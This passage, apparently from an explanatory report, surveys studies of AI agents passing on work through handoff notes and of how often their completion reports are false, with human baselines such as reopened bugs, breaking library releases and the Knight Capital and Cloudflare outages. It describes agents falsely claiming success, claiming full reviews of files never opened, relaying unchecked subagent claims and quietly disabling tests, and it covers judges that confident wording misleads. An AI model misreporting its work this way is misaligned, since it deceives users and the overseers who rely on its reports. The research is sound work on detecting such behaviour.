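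The receivers got either the end of the transcript, in its original words, or structured notes that GPT-4.1 had written from the full history. The notes organised the relevant facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. Both versions had the same number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, so any advantage from the notes could not be due to their length.

The results for GPT-5.4 on the 739 synthetic tasks also include three other conditions:

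| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured notes | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Structured notes recovered 7.4 of the 13.2 points that GPT-5.4 lost when it saw only the recent transcript. A prose summary did not help. However, some of the summaries had been cut short to fit, and the model writing the notes for the coding reports had an unfair advantage because it had seen the names of the required fields. On the 429 tasks without either problem, the average score was still 3.04 points higher with notes than with summaries.

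As the last row of the table shows, GPT-5.4 failed about 42% of the tasks even with the full history, but only about 15% when told the correct current state. The record usually contained the necessary information, but the model did not always work out what had been settled and what remained, a problem that a longer transcript would not solve.

Notes helped most with facts from early in the work. In the repository tasks, they preserved on average 93.0% of the relevant file locations the first agent had found, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript. All six receivers found relevant lines of code more accurately with the notes. GPT-5.4's score roughly tripled, from 0.075 to 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed lines and irrelevant ones. That is still low, so the second agent would have much searching left to do.

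A receiver can also have the right information and still act wrongly. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which both the notes and the transcript explicitly recorded a completed address update. The receiver repeated the update in two of the 114 runs with notes and in none of the runs with transcripts. The two repeats came from Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 on the same task. Qwen then ended without submitting the required report, although it had submitted one when given the transcript. Two cases are too few to show that the notes caused the error. Writing the same address twice does little harm, but repeating a refund would cost the shop money.

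Across the wider set of tool tasks, notes raised receivers' success at reporting completed work from 77.3% to 87.3%. Compliance with the limit on the number of updates stayed at about 95%. This suggests that notes improve an agent's account of the work more readily than its actions, though compliance had little room to improve.

The advantage of notes also depends on how strict the grading is. Under the main rules, notes increased the share of fully successful tasks by 7 to 12 points for all six receivers. When the receiver also had to report the order's status correctly in one particular field, only GPT-5.4 still did better with notes. The other five did worse by 4 to 10 points, although only Qwen's loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. Notes can evidently omit a detail that the raw transcript would have kept.

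The six receivers do not include the strongest current models, and the researchers selected synthetic tasks that depend on earlier history, which may exaggerate the benefit of notes. In the coding tasks, the receivers only wrote reports and did not change files or run tests. The study supports passing on structured notes, preferably with access to the full history, but it does not show how much more code would get finished as a result.

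### What belongs in a handoff record

Nobody has yet tested the entries in a handoff record one by one. The failures in these benchmarks still give a fair idea of what the next person or agent needs. If the shop's agent had to stop halfway, a useful record might contain the following:

- The manager wants customers to be able to correct a delivery address after ordering.
- The orders service returns the four-part address. All its tests passed on the version now in the repository.
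- The website has a form for editing the address, but nobody has tried it in a browser.
- Work on the billing export and the support instructions has not started.
- The billing manager has not yet said whether an invoice can show the address on several lines. She asked for time on Monday and needs a reminder on Wednesday.
- The head of the web team decided that customers must choose the country from a list. Her message is in the project chat.
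- Only the operations manager can approve the release date, and nobody has given the contractor one.
- The agent corrected the address on one test order. The next agent should look at that order before changing it again.

The manager's purpose stays at the top of the record because a list of edited files would not show that customers still cannot use the feature. The record also separates work somebody has checked from work somebody has only written, which many of Opus 5.5's claims in SWE-CoWork failed to do. An entry like the one about the billing manager would have helped in the 153 cases where Opus never returned to a colleague, and the entry about the release date guards against promises like the one made to the advertiser. For unfinished coding, Li and colleagues also include failed attempts and working hypotheses, which could save the next agent from repeating an experiment.

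Each claim should come with some way to check it, such as the version of the code that passed or the message where somebody made a decision. In the repeated-update task, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up the order first, then submitted its report without changing the address again. Checking first takes one extra step and protects the receiver if the record is out of date.

It also protects against a record that was wrong from the start. Li and colleagues tested only a single handoff, but they point out that when an agent wrongly records an operation as complete, a later agent may skip work that still needs doing. The false entry can then pass into the next set of notes, where it looks as if two agents have confirmed it.

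## How accurate are agents' reports that the work is finished?

The shop's manager learned about the renamed field from one message reporting that the job was done. Unless they open the website or read the code, she and any agent that takes over the next morning have only that message to rely on. If it is wrong, nobody will look for the blank order pages until a customer complains.

Even an honest report leaves out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with the tool-call logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one in eleven actions. Some omission is reasonable, since sessions averaged about 60 tool calls and few people want to read about them all. But reports covered the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed a human correction, so readers couldn't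 use a report's level of detail to spot the sessions that would need one.

### False success among failed runs

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on tau2-bench and AppWorld, which both check the state of the system regardless of what the agent says. The tau2-bench data came from a public leaderboard and covered 9,876 runs by eight models; 1,730 of the runs failed. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. If the message claimed a completed action and admitted no problem, the run counted as false success. If it admitted a problem, as in "I'm unable to apply that override", the run counted as honest failure. Human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

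In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs. For a customer told that her refund is on its way, the more relevant figure is the chance that such a message is false. That chance was about 12%, assuming agents also claimed success in every successful run.

False success accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

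The AppWorld figure of 75.8% is narrower because it covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded an explicit status. Agents there can write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. After Advani excluded runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always wrote "success", 1,879 failed runs remained, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old.

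### Why telecom was different

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer operates the phone in these tasks, so an agent that says too early that mobile data is back will soon be told that it isn't. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and a customer who is told about a refund can't check for it.

This is a good reason to think independent checking helps, but it is not proof. The 3% is 15 runs in one domain, and telecom tasks differ from the others in their tools and problems as well as in who can act. Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. A direct test would give agents the same refund tasks twice, once with a customer who can see her account and once with one who cannot.

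*AutoformBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from mathematics. Its agents write mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Of 2,969 reports that a problem was solved or unsolved, 2,959 (99.66%) matched the grader's verdict, and the other ten were all false claims of success. These agents could presumably run the proof checker before they reported, and it tests nearly everything the task requires. The orders service's repository has no test that covers the shop's request as fully. The 99.66% is not comparable with Advani's percentages because it includes successful runs and the models are newer.

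### Why model judges did poorly

A company could ask a second model to read each conversation and flag the false successes. Advani tried this with five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several sets of instructions. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

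The judges' best score was 0.64, reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full specification of the correct result did not raise it. The judges apparently took confident language as evidence of success, since they rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. On AppWorld, where they saw only the agent's calls to the apps, they seemed to take a long series of calls as a sign of completion, even if the agent had only read data.

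A simple statistical classifier based on the words in the closing message scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff could review a tenth of the conversations, those flagged by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, while those flagged by the best judge would include only 13%. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged would still be false alarms. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of each business. Its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

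The judges were mostly older models, and they could read the transcript but not query the database. Access to tools is not enough, however, since the reviewers in BOBA could run tests and still did little better than chance. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder found unsupported by the log, so they drew no conclusions from its count of false claims.

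### Reports in real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, read 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to log. They called a claim unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or didn't fully support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

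That rate includes unfaithful claims about minor things, such as one agent's report of 14 pending to-do items when there were ten, so it doesn't measure how often agents falsely announce a finished job. To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. This sample may exaggerate the share, because users are probably quicker to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of why it broke.

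One of these cases closely resembles the shop's problem. A user wanted a web page to offer a dropdown list of domains. The agent updated a form and the server code behind it, ran a build that passed, and reported, "All changes are in place". But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, where the user needed the dropdown, and these were still plain text boxes.

In another case, the agent merged two versions of the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request was tied to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. Sorting out a challenged report took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A few much longer cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

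Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each claim with the session's earlier records. They gave the detector the types of error they had found and withheld everything that happened after the report. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Result on 2,356 claims from 409 reports | FaithDetector | Same model, simple question |
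|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 accounts for both missed claims and false alarms, and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. The reports were a natural sample, separate from the challenged claims that had shaped the detector. In one case, FaithDetector caught a claim of "infinite scroll" for a list that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The detector was scored against human labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors.

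These results are far better than those of Advani's judges, partly because the model is newer and partly because the question is easier. FaithDetector checks whether the records support a particular statement, while Advani's judges had to judge whether a whole task had succeeded. A report on an unfinished job can still pass FaithDetector's check if it describes only what the agent did.

Tang and colleagues analysed episodes in which developers objected, and 22.58% of these involved misreporting. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user messages, so false reports may not have become more frequent.

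Misreporting's share of episodes may have grown because people changed how they use agents. It made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 20.36% in code editors. Command-line sessions were more common in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

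A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* finds severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Its examples of severe misconduct include agents that falsely claimed a reviewing agent's approval. An honest mistake about which text boxes a page contains would presumably not count as severe misrepresentation.

### Claims to have read everything

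In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of claim that they could check mechanically. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files, such as a payments service's code before release, and to explain how it scoped the review. The files fit within every model's context limit. A file counts as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

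Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The agent claimed a full review in 409 of those runs and did not disclose the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The misses came from not reading, rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the rest still needed to be reviewed.

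In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to share the review with subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs. Coverage improved, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. With this setup, the main agent also has to rely on reports from its subagents. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

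The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they designed with large sets of files and scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model. Within those limits, the finding is strong because the agent's own record shows which files it never opened.

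### What each study counts as false

The percentages in these studies range from less than 1% to about 80%, mostly because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counts as false | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | The closing message claims success, but the task failed | Failed runs | 45–48% |
| Advani, AppWorld | The agent recorded "success", but the task failed | Failed runs with an explicit status | 75.8% |
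| Yang and colleagues | The records contradict or do not support at least one claim | Work reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims a full review or does not disclose the gap | Reviews with an unread file | 80.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | The agent misreported its work and the developer objected | Episodes of developer objection | 22.58% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | The agent severely misrepresented its success | Sessions | About 2% |
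| *AutoformBench* | The agent reported a solution that the grader rejected | Recorded reports, including true ones | 0.34% |

If the shop's agent wrote, "I renamed the field and all the service's tests pass," Yang and colleagues would find nothing unfaithful in the report, because both statements are true. Advani's method might count it as false success, because the agent reports a completed action after a failed task. If the manager had asked the agent to check every client, Smyth and colleagues would object that the report doesn't mention the website. If the agent had written, "The job is done," all three would have reason to count the report as false, although Advani's method would also need a grader that opened the website.

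The real-world studies are also not fully independent, because their data overlap. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and it supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Code.

### What the model makers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and some now cover false claims of completion. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June card, quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for the new model, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed tasks. It also says the model is less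 honest under pressure, because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. This result is compatible with the 4.6% because summarising code and reviewing a large set of files are different tasks, but a low rate on one honesty test does not guarantee a low rate on another. Fable 5 read every file in 47% of runs, more than any other model, so it had fewer incomplete reviews to misreport.

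Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, gives advice on turns that end before the work is done and has a separate section on final reports. The company evidently still expects some users to have trouble with both.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. They also report that when an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

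### Deception, carelessness or habit?

A false report could be deception, in which the agent has registered that the work is unfinished and hides it. It could also be a careless inference from partial evidence. Or training could have made agents normally end a run by saying the work is complete, whether or not it is. We can't tell these explanations apart from the rates above, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that requires no judgement about intent.

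Many cases look careless. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection filtered a code checker's output to the line beginning "Checked 236 files", then reported "All clean", although that line shows only that the check ran. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. In the AgentSWE experiments, Wang and colleagues found six unsupported reports about newly built agents. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

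All nine unsupported final reports that Wang and colleagues found claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. These one-sided errors don't prove that agents have a motive to mislead, because an honest agent could make them too. An agent that wrongly believes its work is finished will stop and report completion, but one that wrongly believes its work is broken will usually keep working rather than report failure.

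Carelessness explains the OverclaimBench results less well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. If agents had simply lost track of a few files, the false claims should have come mostly from those that had read nearly everything. The claim looks more like a habitual phrase than a miscount. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found something similar in real sessions, though their method compared only six broad types of action. The further the work departed from the agent's original plan, the more the report resembled that plan. An agent that writes its summary from the plan instead of the log would make false claims without intending to mislead.

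Training can leave such a habit uncorrected. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by a permitted route. In two runs, the system rejected the first attempt. One agent apologised, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later delivered them properly and received full reward, because the grader checked only the final state. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training might even penalise honesty if graders score a report of complete work higher than one that discloses a gap, but they did not test this.

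The best evidence of deception comes from agents' written reasoning. Some agents in the 8,600 sessions reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Such cases appear to be a small minority. Carelessness and habit probably account for most false reports, though an agent can conceal something without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Experiments could separate the explanations better. Just before an agent writes its report, researchers could show it a list of the files it opened. If false claims largely disappear, carelessness was the likely cause. Researchers could also show the list to two groups of agents, telling one group that the reader will compare the report with the log and the other that nobody will. A large difference in false claims between the groups would point to concealment. To test for habit, researchers could train two copies of a model on the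 same tasks and have the grader check only one copy's reports against the log.

A model's internal activity could also help show whether its reports are accurate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method from the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which an investigator examines this activity and a judge scores whether a particular state influenced the model's behaviour. In principle, the same method could look for signs that a model has registered the work as unfinished while it writes "done". The card reports using it to study whether the model treats a situation as a test, and 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Until someone measures that, it is uncertain whether a model that reports honestly in a test will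 also do so at work.

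## How often do human developers leave a change unfinished?

Human developers also sometimes rename a field and forget to update the billing export. An agent's failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make the same kind of mistake. Researchers have studied this by counting bug fixes that needed another fix and library releases that broke the programs using them.

### Fixes that needed another fix

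When programmers fix a bug in an open-source project, they usually cite the bug report's number in the commit, which is a recorded set of edits. In 2012, Park and colleagues used these numbers to find supplementary fixes, meaning later commits for a bug that somebody had already fixed once. They studied Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and two parts of the programming environment Eclipse. Between 22.5% and 32.8% of the resolved bugs in their study had more than one fix, according to *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs*. In that 2014 paper, An, Khomh and Adams repeated the study and added two projects. They found rates of 17.2% to 26.9% in four of the five projects, but only 10.3% in the browser engine WebKit, where many commit messages cite no bug number that the search could match.

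Developers may submit a fix in planned pieces, as An and colleagues point out, so a second commit does not prove that the first one failed. The method still counts those pieces as supplementary fixes. For one Mozilla bug, a first commit in October 2008 made part of the project build in parallel, a second extended this about a year later, and a third, the only clear correction, followed within three days to repair a breakage.

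A stricter measure is the share of bug reports that were closed and later reopened, which was 5.3% to 13.7%. Someone who closes a report is saying the job is done, so these reports are the nearest human counterpart to an agent's false success. Between 33% and 57.5% of the reopened bugs had only one commit attached. An and colleagues conclude that most of these were closed too early, not fixed incorrectly.

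They also summarise the causes that Park and colleagues found. Developers forgot to carry a change over to a sibling version of the same code, mishandled conditions, or left a refactoring incomplete. GPT-5.6-sol made the first kind of mistake when it changed Sentry's Go kit but not the Python and Ruby kits. But near-copies account for only a small part of the omissions. In Mozilla and several Eclipse projects, only 7% to 17% of supplementary patches resembled the first patch, and 16% to 46% were in code that had no direct structural link, such as a function call, to the first patch. A developer who searched for similar code and followed every call would still have missed some of the places that needed changing.

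Other fixes are wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for fixes to concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time.

In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never touched the files before. An agent that starts each request in a new conversation is in a similar position. The 27% figure alone does not show that unfamiliarity causes mistakes, because newcomers may have written a similar share of the correct fixes. But Yin and colleagues conclude that the developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code.

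Other estimates are lower. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software analyst Capers Jones, who estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. Because that is a share of bugs rather than fixes, it cannot be compared directly with Jones's figure or Yin's. None of these studies separates fixes that were right but incomplete from fixes that were wrong from the start.

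### Releases that break their users

A library is code that other programs include and call, so a change to its interface can break programs whose owners did nothing. Semantic versioning is a convention for warning them. Each release has a number with three parts, such as 2.4.1, and the part that goes up tells users what to expect:

- **Major (2.4.1 to 3.0.0):** the release may contain breaking changes.
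- **Minor (2.4.1 to 2.5.0):** the release adds functions and should break nothing.
- **Patch (2.4.1 to 2.4.2):** the release fixes bugs and should break nothing.

Versions that begin with zero are for early development and come with no guarantee of compatibility. If the shop's orders service were a library, renaming `address` would require a new major version.

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, tested how well developers follow these rules. They examined 22,205 libraries from Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, as of July 2011. Around a third of releases contained at least one breaking change, and minor releases contained them as often as major ones, which would make the version number nearly useless as a warning.

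In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with data up to 2018 and a more accurate detector. They included only libraries that at least one outside project used, which was 12% of everything in the store. They also corrected for releases published out of numerical order. Maintainers sometimes publish version 2.4 after 3.0 for users still on version 2, and the earlier method would have treated the step from 3.0 to 2.4 as an upgrade.

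| Type of release | Releases with a breaking change, Raemaekers and colleagues | Releases with a breaking change, Ochoa and colleagues | Clients that would break, Ochoa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Early development (version 0) | not counted | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| All | 30.0% | 22.0% | 7.9% |

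In the replication, major releases break things far more often than patches do, so version numbers are more informative than the original study indicated. When Ochoa and colleagues applied their method to the original data, 72.7% of major upgrades contained a breaking change, twice the rate that Raemaekers and colleagues had reported, so the longer period does not explain the difference between the two studies.

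"Breaking Bad? Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in Maven Central" concludes that 83.4% of library upgrades comply with semantic versioning. That figure overstates how safe upgrades are, because every major release complies no matter what it breaks. Among minor and patch releases, which shouldn't break existing code, 20.1% contained a breaking change. That rate fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

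### Why so few clients break

The numbers in the last column of the table are much lower than those beside them because a release counts as breaking if it removes a single public function, even one that nobody calls. To find out which clients would be affected, Ochoa and colleagues randomly sampled 15,701 pairs of a client and an available upgrade, and searched each client's code for uses of the parts that the upgrade changed. Most clients did not use those parts, but the ones that did were likely to break.

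Suppose a new release of a library removes a function that 5 of the library's 100 clients call. The release is breaking, but it does not affect the other 95 clients. Ochoa and colleagues think developers probably make such changes in parts of the library that they expect few people to use.

The 7.9% is therefore an average over many obscure changes, and it would be a bad guide for the shop, where the change affects every client. The shop's clients also can't postpone the change. A program that includes a library can keep the old version until its owner has time to adapt, and the 7.9% describes what would happen if clients upgraded. But the website calls a running service, and the old version is gone as soon as the new one replaces it.

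Even adding a function to a library can break code that uses it. In April 2013, version 3.1.0 of the JavaServlet library added `changeSessionId` to an interface, which in Java is a list of functions that certain other code must supply. Code in the widely used Spring framework lacked the new function, so the release could break it, although the library's developers had raised only the minor version number.

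### Behaviour that nobody promised

Ochoa's detector, like the one Ferdous and colleagues used on pull requests, compares only the form of the code, so it misses changes in behaviour. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, looked for both kinds of break by running tests. They took a random sample of 384 packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and recreated their past releases with the dependencies each would have used at the time. They ran the tests of 3,230 releases and investigated all 1,276 failures by hand. Changes in dependencies had caused 450 of the failures, which is 13.9% of the releases tested. These failures affected 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%).

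Only 51 of the 1,909 packages that the clients depended on (2.6%) had caused such a failure. On Maven Central, the share of breaking releases was higher than the share of broken clients, but here the suppliers' rate is lower than the clients'. The main reason is that Venturini and colleagues count a change only if it made a client fail, so they do not count the removal of an unused function. A typical client also had nine direct suppliers and could fail because of any of them, or because of a supplier's supplier.

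They sorted the breaks into 64 cases. Changed features, such as a new default setting, caused 25, the largest group. A renamed function caused only two. A changed data type caused nine, but those nine accounted for 213 of the 450 broken releases. If the shop's clients resembled these packages, splitting the address into four parts would be a more typical source of trouble than renaming it.

About 44% of the breaks arrived in minor releases and another 44% in patches. One reason is that npm installs new minor and patch versions automatically by default, so clients receive them without deciding to. Suppliers took a median of seven days to publish a repair, but recovery took about 134 days when clients had to fix the problem themselves or did so before the supplier.

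Some of these suppliers had followed the rules. For example, version 4.3.0 of terser, a program that shrinks JavaScript code, began putting an extra pair of brackets around certain functions. The brackets do not change what the code does, but they caused a test in the package assetgraph-builder to fail because it compared the output with an exact piece of text. The package's developers then rewrote the test to accept either form.

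This is an example of Hyrum's Law, since a client had come to depend on a detail that nobody had promised. Semantic versioning offers limited protection against this, because maintainers can raise the major version number only for a change they know is breaking, and terser's maintainers had little reason to suspect that anyone relied on the position of a bracket. Venturini and colleagues could not tell whether a package's maintainers had broken a promise or a client had used the package in an unusual way, because packages rarely have a formal specification of what their maintainers promised.

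A dependency of this kind can also stay harmless for years. In November 2015, the package ember-cli-qunit changed the type of an object that one of its functions returned. Its client kept working, so tests run that day would have passed. In August 2018, a different package, broccoli-plugin, began to check the types of such objects more strictly, and the combination failed.

The most recent evidence is *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies covering Java, JavaScript, Python, web APIs and Linux distributions. It found that existing tools detect changes in the form of code well but detect changes in behaviour poorly. Indirect dependencies, which the client's owner may never have heard of, are the largest single source of breaks that reach clients. The review also describes violations of semantic versioning as systematic. That is compatible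 with one in five supposedly safe releases containing a breaking change, though it sounds harsher than the 83.4% compliance on Maven Central.

In the review, maintenance and design improvements account for more breaking changes than new features do. Agents' pull requests also had their highest rates of potential breaks in refactoring and chores, so the pattern is at least not unique to agents.

### One server out of eight

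Averages like these say little about how bad a single omission can be. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers lacked a piece of new code. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings, traces the loss to two changes seven years apart. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

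The servers split each customer's order to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg had once been part of this process, and a counter stopped it when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the company moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, nothing would have stopped the function once it started, but this did no harm because nobody was using it.

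In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

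The new code worked on all seven servers where Knight had installed it, so a test on any of them would have passed. The failure happened because the flag now had two meanings and one server still acted on the old one. Knight's staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven good servers. This restored the old program but not the old meaning of the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Undoing a change has to account for everything that has adapted to it in the meantime.

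The SEC says Knight lacked a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check of the deployment", and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Staff had another chance to catch the problem that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

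The double-check would have been the easiest remedy. A control comparing the orders leaving each server with those entering it would have been more useful in the long run, because it would also have caught excess orders from other causes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### A list that became accurate

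Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see descriptions of tables they could already read. They wanted to control each user's queries more precisely. According to Cloudflare's account, published that day, the change worked as intended, and users now got complete information about their tables (Cloudflare, 2025).

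Another program queried this database every few minutes for the columns of one table and used the results to build a file that helped Cloudflare's network tell bots from human visitors. The query specified the table's name but not its database. This caused no problems while only one database was visible, but after the change the same table appeared in a second one, and the results contained duplicates.

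The resulting file was about twice its normal size. Each entry in it describes one feature, a trait that helps to identify bots. The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. The software had no way to handle this error and crashed, so people trying to reach customers' websites got an error page.

The cause was hard to find because the engineers were updating the database in stages. The program produced a bad file only when its query reached a part they had already updated, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

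Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no error pages, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people. A check that only tested whether pages loaded would not have detected this.

The failure is another example of Hyrum's Law. The program depended on the second database being invisible, which nobody had promised. An engineer who searched for programs that used the second database would not have found this one, because its query never mentioned that database.

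Cloudflare's first planned remedy is to treat configuration files it generates as cautiously as files from its users. If the routing software had checked the number of features before loading the file, and kept the previous file when the check failed, the outage would not have happened. This check protects the routing software against any bad file, whatever caused it. Engineers could also have checked earlier, by running the file-building program on the first updated part of the database and comparing its output with the last good file. This earlier check, which Cloudflare does not list among its remedies, would have required engineers to know that the program existed but not to predict how it would fail.

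### Can these rates serve as a baseline for agents?

Some of the human rates are similar to the agents' rates, but this is mostly coincidence because the figures describe different stages of the work. Jones estimates that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, while 8.6% of requests in BOBA caused a new failure. People reopened 5.3% to 13.7% of bug reports, while agents falsely claimed success in one in ten airline and retail runs.

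The human fixes were already in the project's code, often after a colleague's review, when someone found that they were incomplete. Most benchmarks grade an agent's first submission, without a reviewer who could send it back. If researchers graded programmers' first drafts the same way, the human rates of incomplete fixes would probably be higher.

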